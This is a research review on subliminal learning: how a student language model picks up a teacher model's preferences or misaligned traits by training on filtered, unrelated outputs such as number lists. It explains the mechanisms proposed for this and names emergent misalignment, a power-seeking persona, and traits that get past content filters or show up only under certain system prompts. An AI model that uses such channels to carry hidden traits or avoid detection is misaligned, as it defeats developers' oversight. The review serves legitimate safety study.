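The student starts at $\theta_0$, so its outputs differ from the teacher's by $Jd$. It trains to reduce the squared difference

$$L(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert F(\theta) - F(\theta_0 + d)\rVert^2$$

The gradient of $L$, the direction in which it rises fastest, is $-J^\top J d$ at the starting point. Training takes a step in the opposite direction, with a small positive number $\eta$ setting its length:

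$$\Delta = \eta\, J^\top J d$$

To see whether this step goes towards the teacher, take its inner product with $d$:

$$d \cdot \Delta = \eta\, d^\top J^\top J d = \eta\,\lVert Jd \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A squared length cannot be negative. If it is positive, the student's step makes an angle of less than 90 degrees with the direction of the teacher, and a small enough step brings the student closer. It is zero only if, to this order of approximation, the teacher's change in weights does not affect its outputs on the transfer data. Matching probabilities by minimizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence puts an extra matrix between $J^\top$ and $J$, but the product still cannot be negative.

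The result also says something about behaviour. Suppose the teacher came from one small step on its own training loss $L_T$, so that $d = -\varepsilon \nabla L_T(\theta_0)$ for some small $\varepsilon$. The student's step then changes that loss by approximately

$$\nabla L_T(\theta_0) \cdot \Delta = -\frac{\eta}{\varepsilon}\,\lVert Jd \rVert^2 \le 0$$

The student does no worse on the teacher's training task, and usually slightly better, although it never trained on that task. One author gave the example of a teacher trained on the sentence "My favorite animal is the owl". After the student takes one training step to imitate the teacher on number lists, it should assign this sentence at least as high a probability as before.

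The derivation requires the teacher and student to start from the same base model. If the student started from different weights, its outputs would differ from the teacher's for many reasons besides $d$, and the first training step would mostly reduce those other differences.

### What the theorem leaves open

The argument is the same whether $d$ contains a fondness for owls or the melting point of an invented compound. But the theorem gives no minimum size for the effect, so it doesn't show that facts must transfer too.

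Suppose a model has only two weights, $a$ and $b$, and its output on number lists is $a + 0.1b$. The teacher's training raised $b$ by one small unit and left $a$ alone, so its output on number lists rose by 0.1. When the student is trained to match that output, gradient descent changes $a$ ten times as much as $b$, because $a$ has ten times as much influence on the output. By the time the student matches the teacher exactly on number lists, it has raised $a$ by about 0.099 units and $b$ by about 0.0099, so it has recovered only about 1% of what the teacher learned. More varied transfer data could recover more if it included outputs that depended on $a$ and $b$ in other proportions.

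A LessWrong reader made this objection in general terms. Before seeing the experiments, one might have expected training on unrelated outputs to move the student almost at right angles to the teacher's change, and the theorem allows that. One of the authors agreed, writing that "armed only with the theorem, I would not have predicted our results", but still found the theorem informative because it excludes half of the possible outcomes. The author compared it to a proof that a butterfly's wingbeat never makes a hurricane less likely. The proof also gives a formula for the size of the effect, in terms of inner products between the gradients of teacher and student.

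The guarantee covers the teacher's training loss as a whole. If a teacher learned two invented melting points in the same step, a student could get better at one and worse at the other, as long as the total loss did not rise. The same author had asked two AI models, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Opus 4, whether a student trained to imitate its teacher on one kind of input could end up further from the teacher on another kind. Both answered yes. In the discussion, their answers were treated as mistakes that the theorem exposed, but they were right for the question as worded, because the theorem does not rule out individual outputs moving further from the teacher's.

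The experiments with language models also break several of the theorem's conditions, as the author acknowledged:

- The theorem assumes that the student matches the teacher's logits. The students in the experiments trained on sampled text. On average over many samples this pushes the weights in the same direction, but each sample adds noise.
- It assumes unfiltered outputs. A filter changes what the student imitates, so part of each step teaches it the approved format.
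- It assumes that teacher and student are each one small step from the base model. Real fine-tuning takes many steps.

The owl teachers that Cloud and colleagues made with a system prompt fall outside it altogether, because for them $d$ is zero.

Two later papers examine what happens over many training steps. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) treats the theorem as valid only near the shared starting point. As the teacher moves away from that point, its outputs at first become more distinctive, which gives the student a clearer signal, but transfer can collapse if the teacher moves too far. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) separate the teacher's training steps on a given example from its steps on all the others. They argue that a component that favours transfer persists over many steps, although the changing weights and the other examples mean that the expression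 is no longer the perfect square that guaranteed the one-step result.

### A digit classifier trained on noise

Cloud and colleagues tested the idea in a network small enough to approximate the theory's setting. The network classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. It has one output for each of the ten digits, plus a few auxiliary outputs that don't represent anything. The teacher is trained on labelled digits, with an objective that leaves out the auxiliary outputs. Those outputs still change, because they depend on the same hidden layers as the digit outputs. The student starts from the same random initial weights as the teacher and is trained only to match the teacher's auxiliary outputs on images of random noise. It learns to classify digits far better than chance, although its training includes no digit images, labels or digit outputs from the teacher.

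*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) repeated this 100 times with three auxiliary outputs. The students classified 55.3% of the test digits correctly on average, where guessing would give about 10%. Accuracy ranged from 26.3% to 76.0% depending on the random seed.

Kitkana and Arora also checked whether the theorem's prediction for the first step held for later ones. At each step they compared the direction of the student's training with the direction that would have improved its digit recognition. The two agreed (had a positive inner product) on 78% of steps, but only very weakly, with an average cosine of 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. This slight bias persisted over many steps, which was enough to move the student towards the skill. When they removed the part of each step that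 helped with digits, accuracy fell to 10.1%, while the student matched the auxiliary outputs just as well as before. As with the two-weight model, the student could imitate the teacher perfectly on the transfer data without learning what the teacher had learned.

The weights that connect the last hidden layer to the ten digit outputs receive no training at all in the student, because the auxiliary outputs do not depend on them. They keep their random starting values. The student's hidden layers must therefore have learned features that happen to work with those particular random weights, and they could do so because the teacher's hidden layers had adapted to the same ones. Li and colleagues express this in a formula. In the one-step case, with one digit image and one noise image, the change in the student's ten digit scores is approximately

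$$\Delta z \approx \eta\,\eta_T\, M M^\top \left(-\nabla_z \ell_T\right), \qquad M = W_z K W_h^\top$$

Here $-\nabla_z \ell_T$ is the correction that the label would have provided, and $\eta$ and $\eta_T$ are the step sizes of student and teacher. $W_z$ and $W_h$ are the weights leading to the digit outputs and the auxiliary outputs. $K$ measures how strongly training on the noise image affects the hidden features of the digit image. $MM^\top$ plays the same role as $J^\top J$ in the theorem and guarantees that the change never opposes the correction.

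The formula also shows that, with three auxiliary outputs, $MM^\top$ can pass on at most three independent directions of correction from one noise image. Li and colleagues found that the number of auxiliary outputs affected how much the student learned, as the formula predicts. They also explain that random noise works better than real images because noise stimulates all parts of the network, while structured images can leave $K$ close to zero.

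This already looks like the transfer of a skill. The common ancestor of teacher and student is a set of random numbers that cannot recognize digits, so the student had no latent knowledge to draw on. By the common-ancestor test, the student's knowledge of digit shapes came from the teacher's outputs on noise. The channel can carry information that the student never had, at least in a small network under favourable conditions.

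Conditions are much less favourable in a language model. Kitkana and Arora's network has about 270,000 weights, and its student receives the teacher's exact probabilities over three auxiliary outputs for 60,000 images. That gives it two independent numbers per image, or 120,000 in total. An owl student has billions of weights and is trained on 10,000 short lists, in which each number is a single draw from the teacher's probabilities. Number lists are also a narrow kind of input, closer to the structured images than to noise. Digit recognition, moreover, has a lot of internal regularity, so a student that learns it only roughly can still score 55%.

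### The Arc Constant

In the LessWrong discussion of the announcement, a reader thinking of the digit classifier asked how detailed a transferred trait could be. The reader proposed inventing an "Arc Constant" that begins 5.16046054199879 and continues for a couple of hundred made-up digits. Researchers would fine-tune a teacher until it could recite the constant, train a student on the teacher's stories or continuations of random sequences, and then ask the student for the constant. If the student answered correctly, complex knowledge that the models' common ancestor lacked would have passed through unrelated text.

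The reader guessed that this would fail. In the reader's view, fine-tuning pushes the model in some direction, which changes many unrelated outputs. Someone who sees only those outputs can work out the direction only approximately. That might be enough to strengthen a behaviour the model already has, but not to teach it a new one.

Cloud and colleagues replied that they had no definite answer about how complex or precise a transferred trait could be. They had failed to transmit wealth-seeking behaviour, and a student trained on numbers from a teacher with a preference for owls might also show a stronger preference for other birds. They predicted that a password or number sequence of arbitrary length was unlikely to transfer.

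This was an informed guess, and their examples support it only in part. Wealth-seeking is a disposition, so its failure to transfer shows that some dispositions don't transfer either, but it is weak evidence about facts. The spread from owls to other birds is more relevant, because it suggests that the student receives an imprecise version of the teacher's trait. A student can still pick up a liking for birds that way, but it would get a constant wrong. The reader liked the idea of a password and suggested a passphrase, so that researchers could measure the probability the student assigned to the correct one and detect partial transfer even if the student never produced it.

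## August 2025 to mid-2026: the search for a mechanism and the steering-vector account

Cloud and colleagues could only guess that a long password would fail to transfer, because nobody knew how a preference for owls got into a list of numbers or how another model learned it from that list. Over the following year, several groups proposed explanations with different implications for whether facts can transfer.

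### Entangled tokens

Zur, Loftus and colleagues (2025), in *It's Owl in the Numbers*, started from the last step of a language model's computation. By then the model has turned the text so far into a list $h$ of a few thousand numbers. For each token $i$ in its vocabulary it also has a fixed list $u_i$ of the same length, and the token's logit is the inner product $z_i = u_i \cdot h$. The vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, so these lists cannot all be at right angles to one another. If the model shifts $h$ by a small amount $\varepsilon u_{\text{owl}}$ to make "owl" more likely, the logit of the number 087 changes too:

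$$\Delta z_{087} = \varepsilon\, u_{087} \cdot u_{\text{owl}}$$

The same inner product determines how much the probability of "owl" rises when training makes "087" more likely. Zur and colleagues call two tokens entangled when raising the probability of one raises the probability of the other. On this account, an owl-loving teacher writes "087" slightly more often than it otherwise would, and the student learns to do the same, which also raises its probability of writing "owl".

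To find entangled numbers, Zur and colleagues told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to love owls, asked for its favourite animal, and picked the number with the highest probability among its possible answers. They then tested the reverse by telling an untrained copy to love the number 087, which raised "owl" from a probability of about 1% to one of the five most likely answers. Telling it to love the number 23 raised "cat" from 1% to 90%. These prompts worked for 12 of 18 animals, while hidden transfer had worked for 7. Both methods worked for some animals, such as the penguin, and both failed for others, such as the lion. For most animals, the entangled numbers also appeared more often in lists from the teacher that loved that animal than in other teachers' lists.

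If unlikely tokens such as 087 carry the signal, a teacher that never writes unlikely tokens should not pass on its preference. When Zur and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 nano by excluding every token with a probability below 5%, the transfer rate for owls fell from 60% to about 28%, so unlikely tokens explain at most part of the effect. Cloud and colleagues had also found that shuffling the numbers in a list removed most of the transfer. That is hard to explain if unlikely tokens carry the signal, because shuffling doesn't change how many times 087 appears.

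### Divergence tokens

In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues tested the entanglement account directly. Transfer still occurred when they removed entangled numbers from the data, and when they used greedy decoding, in which the teacher always writes its most likely token, so unlikely ones never appear.

Under greedy decoding, a cat-loving teacher's lists can differ from an owl-loving teacher's only if the system prompt changes which number is most likely at some position. To find these positions, Schrodi and colleagues ran teachers with other preferences over the same lists and marked each token where at least one of them would have written something else. They call these divergence tokens, which made up roughly 5% to 18% of the tokens. Students trained only on the divergence tokens still acquired the preference, while students trained only on the remaining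 tokens acquired little or none of it. Fine-tuning a single early layer was enough for a student to acquire the preference.

The effect was easy to disrupt. It mostly disappeared when Schrodi and colleagues paraphrased the prompts, even though the biased teacher did the paraphrasing. The same usually happened when they mixed lists from Qwen and Gemma teachers with the same preference.

Divergence tokens show where the signal is in the data, but not why a student that learns to write 489 instead of 512 ends up fond of cats. They also don't rule out the transfer of facts. A teacher that has learned an invented melting point will presumably also write a different number than its base model would occasionally. For the student to learn the melting point, those few differences would have to distinguish it from the other things a teacher might have learned.

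### Many weak correlations

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues proposed a more general account in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (2026). Abhishek Shetty, one of the co-authors, derived it in an MIT lecture that Syla and Li (2026) wrote up under the same title. It ignores the model's internal workings and assumes only that the log-probability of a response $r$ to a request $p$ under a system prompt $s$ is roughly an inner product:

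$$\log P(r \mid p, s) \approx \phi(s) \cdot \psi(p, r)$$

Here $\phi(s)$ is a list of numbers that depends only on the system prompt, and $\psi(p,r)$ is one that depends only on the request and response. About 10,000 numbers in each list capture much of the structure in real models. Write $v_s = \phi(s) - \phi(\varnothing)$ for the difference between the system prompt and an empty one. Then

$$\log P(r \mid p, s) - \log P(r \mid p) \approx v_s \cdot \psi(p, r)$$

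If the teacher wrote $r$ under the prompt $s$, the left side is positive on average, because its average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the prompted and unprompted model, which cannot be negative. The $\psi$ of a list of numbers therefore points slightly in the direction of $v_s$ on average. The account also assumes that fine-tuning mainly moves $\phi(\varnothing)$, the model's default state, in the direction of the sum of the training examples' $\psi$. The student then behaves as if it had the system prompt.

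Nobody can see the signal in a single list because it is much smaller than the variation between lists. Suppose, for example, that lists score 0.05 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. One list provides almost no evidence, but the total for 10,000 lists is about 500, with a standard deviation of only 100.

The account also predicts that carefully selected ordinary data can have such effects. Aden-Ali and colleagues took existing datasets of response pairs, each with one response marked as better, and kept the pairs for which a system prompt most increased the model's preference for the better response. They removed examples directly related to the target behaviour and trained students on the rest. According to Syla and Li, the results supported the prediction. The target behaviours included liking an animal, answering in a foreign language after training only on English, and taking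 on a power-seeking persona.

Syla and Li describe such experiments "not as transmitting entirely new information to the model" but as amplifying tendencies it already had. This reading is reasonable for the behaviours tested, since a system prompt can produce all of them. But the formula does not require it, because a system prompt can also state an invented constant, and that prompt has its own $v_s$. The experiments did not test whether anything as exact as a constant would survive an approximation that reduces every possible prompt to about 10,000 numbers.

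### Steering-vector distillation

A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activations to shift its behaviour. They usually add it to the residual stream, the list of numbers that a model keeps for each token and every layer reads and adds to. A suitable vector can make a model talk like a pirate whatever the user asks.

In June 2026, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, proposed that a system prompt like "You love cats" acts on the teacher mostly as a steering vector, and that training on the teacher's numbers builds nearly the same vector into the student. They measured both vectors as average differences in the residual stream $h$:

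$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_{\text{base}}(s_{\text{trait}}, x) - h_{\text{base}}(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\big]$$

$$v_{\text{student}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_{\text{student}}(s_{\text{neutral}}, x) - h_{\text{base}}(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\big]$$

The average is over requests $x$ for more numbers, so neither formula includes questions about animals. The first vector measures how the system prompt changes the base model, and the second measures how fine-tuning changed the student. During training, the student's shift became closely aligned with $v_{\text{teacher}}$. For a control student trained on numbers from a model with a neutral prompt, the cosine stayed at about 0.1.

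Two vectors can be similar without either causing the preference. Blank and colleagues therefore removed and added each of them:

| Where they intervened | Removing the vector | Adding the vector |
|---|---|---|
| In the teacher, while it wrote the numbers | Students hardly acquired the trait, although the teacher still had its system prompt | Students acquired the trait, although the teacher had no system prompt for it |
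| In the finished model, while it answered questions | The student lost more than half of its preference | The untrained base model showed the preference |

The removal test on the student replaced only the student's component along $v_{\text{student}}$ with the base model's and left everything orthogonal to it unchanged. The results were similar with code or paraphrased text as the transfer data, and with different LoRA settings.

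They also repeated the tests with a teacher fine-tuned on 400 questions and answers about loving cats, which is closer to a teacher that has learned a fact. Transfer was weaker, and students named cats in 19.2% of answers after nine passes over the data. Adding $v_{\text{student}}$ to the base model reproduced 58% of the preference, and removing it from the student eliminated over 80% of it.

Given these figures, something besides the vector may contribute to the effect, and Blank and colleagues do not claim a complete explanation. They also measured how well the base model could predict the cat teacher's numbers. Adding $v_{\text{teacher}}$ at a single position closed about 32% of the gap between having no system prompt and having the cat prompt, so the prompt also affects the numbers in ways that this addition does not capture.

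### Traits that fail and vectors that do nothing

Hidden transfer works for some animals but not others, and the steering-vector account offers a way to predict which. Blank and colleagues extracted $v_{\text{teacher}}$ for 16 animals, added each vector to the untrained base model and recorded how often the model then named the animal. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, steering had no effect for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, and none of those four preferences transferred. Across all 16 animals, the correlation between steering and transfer was 0.75, and Llama and OLMo models showed a similar pattern. Steering worked for peacocks, but the preference transferred only when the researchers trained the student for ten passes over the data instead of two.

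The researchers then dropped the system prompt and steered teachers with vectors they chose themselves, including random ones. Each teacher wrote 100,000 lists of numbers. The students learned the vector every time. Their activations shifted in its direction, and they became better at predicting the steered teacher's text. But a student's behaviour changed noticeably only if the vector already had a clear effect on the base model. For example, students talked like pirates when their teacher had been steered with a pirate vector. Students also learned the random vectors, but these corresponded to no recognizable trait.

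To explain how numbers can reveal a vector for cats, Blank and colleagues distinguish two kinds of effect from adding the vector. Some effects follow from its meaning, such as more talk of cats, and the filter removes these. Others are quirks of the particular model, such as a slight preference for one three-digit number over another, and these pass the filter. A different base model has different quirks, which would explain why transfer needs a shared base.

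An experiment in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* supports the idea of accidental connections. The researchers added random noise to the weights of a base model and made both teacher and student from the noisy version. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model. If transfer relied on learned associations, such as cat-loving teachers writing more nines because cats have nine lives, the noise should have weakened it by disrupting those associations.

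The same paper also contains the most direct challenge to Blank and colleagues. When its teachers got their preference from a steering vector, the students imitated that vector. When the teachers got it from a system prompt, the students preferred the animal just as strongly, but their activations were not very similar to the animal's vector. The choice of vector probably explains part of the disagreement. The paper compared students with a general vector for the animal, extracted from requests like "Tell me about cats", while Blank and colleagues used the shift that the system prompt itself produces.

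A second result is harder to reconcile with the steering account. The researchers froze the model and trained only a single vector on the prompted teachers' numbers, and the preference did not reliably transfer. However, they trained that vector at one layer, while Blank and colleagues added theirs at every layer in several of their tests. A third group, Amjith and colleagues, found evidence for the steering account. They measured the constant part of the change in students of prompted teachers, and it had a cosine of 0.63 with the shift from the teacher's system prompt. They also compared each student with three teachers of the same category. After they removed what the three teachers had in common, each student was closest to its own teacher.

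### Why the account points towards dispositions

A steering vector adds the same values to a model's activations whatever the question is, so it is suited to carrying dispositions. One of Blank and colleagues' teacher models had a preference for haiku, and its student answered a request to describe a garden with three short lines of verse. The base model could already write haiku, so the vector only had to make it do so by default.

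Counting the letter "e" in a list of words is different, because the right answer changes with the words. A fixed vector cannot do the counting, and at most it can make the model use a counting method that its weights already contain. Arbitrary facts pose the same problem. A vector that pushes the model towards "217" as a melting point will do so for other compounds too, unless the rest of the network can already detect when the number applies.

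Steering-vector distillation cannot explain all hidden transfer. It should carry dispositions and perhaps revive latent knowledge, but it should not teach a student a new skill or a body of facts. Yet the student in the 2025 digit-classifier experiment learned to recognize digits. Blank and colleagues tried to reproduce that result while training only the network's biases, which are constants and therefore the closest thing such a network has to a steering vector. Accuracy stayed near chance, so the original student must have learned something other than a constant shift. In October 2026, a steering vector also failed to reproduce skills that language models had gained through hidden transfer.

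The random vectors also complicate the argument, because nothing in the base model singles out a particular one. A student that has learned one has therefore received new information by the common-ancestor test. Given enough data, the numbers carried arbitrary content, although that content was of no use to the student. On this account, the main obstacle to transferring a fact is that a constant shift is a poor way to store something the model can later look up.

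### Is hidden transfer an artifact of LoRA?

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* reported in June 2026 that the effect depended on an unusual training set-up, which would limit the interest of these findings. In Qwen2.5-7B, transfer rose and then fell as the LoRA's rank increased. The preference for cats was strongest at rank 8, and those for eagles, owls and wolves at rank 64. Much lower or higher ranks gave weak transfer or none, and full fine-tuning gave none. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer of preferences under full fine-tuning. In their experiments, the student also needed an optimizer such as Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. They argued that under plain gradient descent, a few weights with very large gradients dominated the updates and drowned out the weak signal in the direction of $v_{\text{teacher}}$.

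In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in November, tuning the learning rate (the size of each training step) separately for each rank. The inverted U disappeared, and transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as rank increased. The earlier experiments had used one learning rate for every rank. Under the usual way of scaling a LoRA, low ranks need a much larger learning rate, so the low-rank LoRAs in those experiments had barely learned anything.

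The amount of data explained most of the remaining differences. With 10,000 distinct lists, students with a rank of 32 or more barely acquired a preference for cats. With 25,800 lists, a rank-1 student named the cat in 87% of its answers and a fully fine-tuned student in 3%. With 500,000 lists, transfer was strong at every rank tested and with full fine-tuning. Repeating the 10,000 lists forty times did not have this effect, so the student needs new examples, not just more training. Plain gradient descent also produced transfer with 100,000 distinct lists, but failed to with 10,000 lists repeated for the same number of steps.

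Feng and colleagues interpret this as an effect of regularization, which means limiting how freely a model can fit its training data. A low rank does this, and so does a penalty on large weight changes. When they added such a penalty, a rank-256 student that had barely responded to 10,000 lists reached about the level of a rank-8 student. In their view, a constrained student cannot memorize the lists, so it has to find a simple change that accounts for all of them, such as "behave as if you love cats." They suspect that more complex traits would transfer best at higher ranks. If so, the settings that suit owl experiments could make hidden transfer look more limited than it is.

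Feng and colleagues reported each student at whichever learning rate produced the strongest transfer, excluding students whose writing had become incoherent. Their results therefore show how strong transfer can be, but not how strong a developer should expect it to be with ordinary settings. Amjith and colleagues also saw an effect in fully fine-tuned students, using 100,000 lists and a single learning rate, so hidden transfer is not just an artifact of LoRA. It also does not always involve a small, simple weight change. Feng and colleagues found that many students that showed transfer had weight changes of low effective rank, but those fully fine-tuned on large datasets apparently did not.

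*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* has another main finding, that whether a student shows a trait can depend on the system prompt. Qwen's default system prompt begins by identifying the model as Qwen. The researchers changed the name and maker in that prompt to ChatGPT and OpenAI, then trained a rank-8 student with the new version. The student named the wolf in 97.9% of its answers when tested under the new prompt but in only 0.9% under the default prompt, compared with a baseline of 8.9%. Feng and colleagues always trained and tested with the default prompt, so their results do not bear on this finding. A developer who tests a student under one system prompt could easily miss a trait that appears under another.

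The researchers traced the effect to the word "Qwen". Switching the LoRA on only at that token preserved most of the preference, and switching it off only there removed nearly all of it. The important changes were in early feed-forward layers, which models use to retrieve facts about a named person or thing. The student may therefore learn something closer to a fact about Qwen, that it likes wolves, than to a general mood. This is compatible with the steering account if the name triggers the steering. When the researchers copied the output of those layers into a model that had a ChatGPT prompt and no LoRA, the preference appeared there too, at many different positions in the text.

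### A preference or a more active concept?

The steering account leaves open whether the vector represents loving cats or just cats. In the comparison of loving and hating teachers described earlier, the attitude transferred for crimson but mostly not for cats. Owls were an intermediate case. Students of owl-hating teachers never named the owl as their favourite animal, while students of owl-loving teachers did so in 9% of answers.

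Sampled answers may not show changes in the probabilities of unlikely words, so Amjith and colleagues also looked at the probabilities themselves. On questions about favourites, students of teachers that hated owls or crimson gave the hated thing about 5 to 40 times the probability that the base model did. On questions about what the student hates, every owl and crimson student gave its teacher's animal or colour a higher probability than the base model did, even when the teacher loved it. The LessWrong reader's owl student also became more likely to give "owl" as its least favourite animal. Blank and colleagues, however, state that a cat student will never name the cat as its least favourite, and use this as an argument against token entanglement. Both observations can be true, because the word becomes more likely everywhere but usually starts from such a low probability on questions about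 dislikes that it still almost never appears.

Amjith and colleagues found a similar result with images. They used their student models to process prompts for Qwen-Image, an image generator that normally uses the students' base model to do this. The table shows the increase, in percentage points, in the share of pictures containing a cat.

| Student's teacher | Prompts about a loved animal | Prompts about a hated animal |
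|---|---|---|
| Loved cats | 16.5 | 25.2 |
| Hated cats | 7.8 | 15.1 |

Students of both teachers produced more cats on both sets of prompts. If the attitude had carried over, students of the cat-hating teacher would have produced cats mainly when the prompt asked for a hated animal. But the gap between the two sets of prompts was about the same for both groups of students, so the hatred only weakened the effect.

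To examine the students' weights, Amjith and colleagues scored English words by how strongly a student's LoRA writes in the direction that the base model uses for each word. For students of loving teachers, the name of the trait usually came first among 12,688 words. When they scored all the layers of 19 students of hating teachers, the top word was "disgusting" for every student. They then ranked 90 phrases, such as "owl", "love owl" and "hate owl", and the phrase that matched the teacher's attitude and topic came first for 11 of the 19. The students had evidently picked up the hatred as well as the topic from the numbers, although their answers often didn't show it.

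Whether a teacher loves or hates cats is a very small piece of information, yet training on 100,000 lists did not reliably get it into a student's answers. This makes it seem less likely that a fact such as a melting point could be transferred the same way. But it also means that a student's answers can understate what it has received, so a wrong answer about an invented fact would not prove that nothing about the fact had reached its weights.

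## Why a preference may be easier to pass on than a body of facts

Blank and colleagues traced most of a transferred preference to a single vector in the student's activations. Whether a fact could be transferred the same way depends on how models store facts and dispositions. Researchers have mostly studied this storage separately from hidden transfer.

### Character lies along a few directions

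Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three chat models play 275 roles, including a consultant, a ghost and a bohemian. Each model answered 240 questions in each role, and the researchers averaged its activations over the answers for each role, much as Chen, Arditi and colleagues had done in 2025 to extract "persona vectors" for character traits. The averages are points in a space with thousands of dimensions, and principal component analysis finds the directions along which they vary most. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports that 4 directions accounted for 70% of the variance among roles in Gemma, 8 in Qwen 3 32B and 19 in Llama 3.3 70B.

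Lu and colleagues found that the direction with the most variance ran from the usual helpful assistant to characters such as ghosts and bards, and that it was much the same in all three models. They also found nearly identical directions in Gemma before its chatbot training, so these directions probably come from pre-training. Personality traits show a similar pattern. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026), two directions, one for intellect and one for warmth, account for 59% of the variance among 385 traits in a space of 3,584 dimensions. Psychologists found much the same two in people's judgements of trait words in 1968.

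These numbers are low partly because the method averages over hundreds of questions. Averaging removes whatever depends on the question, so it finds the part of a role that is always present and would miss knowledge needed for only one question. In ordinary conversations, the role directions explained only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in activations. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably concerns the content and syntax of the answers.

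There is more direct evidence about emergent misalignment, the general malice that can follow from fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for its source in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before such fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model the same answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the same speaker as careful. For each of four subject areas, Nadaf kept the four directions (out of 5,120) that best captured the difference. The directions from different areas overlapped by 0.513 on average, compared with 0.0008 for random ones. Nadaf then removed the shared directions from the model's activations, or added them.

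| Model | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on bad advice | 27.7% |
| Same fine-tuning, with the shared directions removed throughout | 0.0% |
| Same fine-tuning, with random directions removed throughout | 27.5% |
| Never fine-tuned, with the shared directions added strongly | 45.4% |

Removing the directions from a model that was already misaligned eliminated only 36% of the misalignment, so the finished disposition does not lie entirely along them. Removing them during training also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice itself, so it may have lost the ability to represent a bad adviser. These results come from one model, but *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) covers four others and reports misalignment rates of up to 62% from strengthening a single internal feature. A search of a million web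 documents for the origin of such features turned up stories about villains and domination. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also describes a "toxic persona" feature, which was more effective than any other at making the original model misaligned.

A disposition that is simple in the activations can still be hard to find in the weights. Nadaf tried to subtract the persona component from the weight changes of misaligned models. The component, as calculated, made up only 0.3% of the total change, and subtracting it did not reduce the misalignment. This need not prevent hidden transfer, because the student only needs a weight change that produces roughly the same shift in activations, even if it differs from the teacher's.

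### Facts as keys and values

An influential account of factual memory comes from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. A feed-forward layer receives a list of numbers $x$ that represents the text so far. Leaving out a constant term, its output is

$$y = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Each $k_i$ is a key that determines how strongly the layer responds to a particular kind of input, and $v_i$ is the value the layer then adds to the output. The function $f$ usually sets negative matches to zero. If a model knows that the Space Needle is in Seattle, the words "Space Needle" should activate certain keys, and their values should make "Seattle" more likely.

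Geva and colleagues examined 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model. For every key, human annotators found at least one pattern in the texts that activated it most, such as phrases ending in a time range. But even in the upper layers, a value's most likely word matched the next word in its key's most activating text at most 3.5% of the time, compared with 0.0004% by chance. A typical input activated hundreds of keys in each layer, and the layer's combined prediction usually differed from every individual value's prediction.

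Meng, Bau and colleagues tested whether feed-forward layers matter for recalling facts in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They added noise to the model's representation of a subject, such as the Space Needle, until the model usually lost the fact. Then they restored its internal states one at a time. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the feed-forward output at the last token of the subject's name recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for the attention output at the same token.

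They also wrote new facts into a single layer. To make the key $k_*$ produce a new value $v_*$, they changed the weight matrix $W$ to

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top$$

where $\Lambda$ is proportional to the difference between the desired output and the current one, and $C$ describes the layer's usual inputs, so that the edit disturbs other memories as little as possible. The added matrix has rank one. On a test with 10,000 statements, the model gave the inserted answer 99.8% of the time, compared with 22.2% before editing.

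Several critics doubt that successful edits show where facts are stored. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, traced 652 facts in another model and found that many seemed to lie outside the layers that editors normally change, yet editing those layers still worked. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in how well an edit worked, and adding the tracing results explained only 0.1 points more. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, call the key-value account "at best, an oversimplification". They found that the same methods could edit grammar, and that edited facts often failed to carry over to equivalent statements. For example, a model that has learned that the capital of Canada is Rome should also agree that Rome is the capital of Canada. In *Darkness Visible* (2026), switching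 off the neurons that supposedly stored a fact raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points, and the paper concludes that these neurons direct information instead of storing it.

These objections make it doubtful that a fact is stored in one place in the network. They matter less for the contrast between facts and dispositions, which doesn't depend on where a fact is stored. To recall a fact, the model has to respond differently to the Space Needle than to the Eiffel Tower, whereas a fondness for owls can be present all the time.

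### How much the weights can store

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on biographies of invented people and calculated how much information the models had stored. After about 1,000 exposures to each fact, models of many sizes and designs stored about two bits per weight. After 100 exposures, the models stored about one bit per weight. When only an eighth of the training text was useful, the amount stored after 100 exposures fell by a factor of 20.

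Later estimates vary with what the researchers count. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues used random sequences instead of facts and got about 3.6 bits per weight. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two results into a range of two to four. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only 0.78 bits, measured with random labels.

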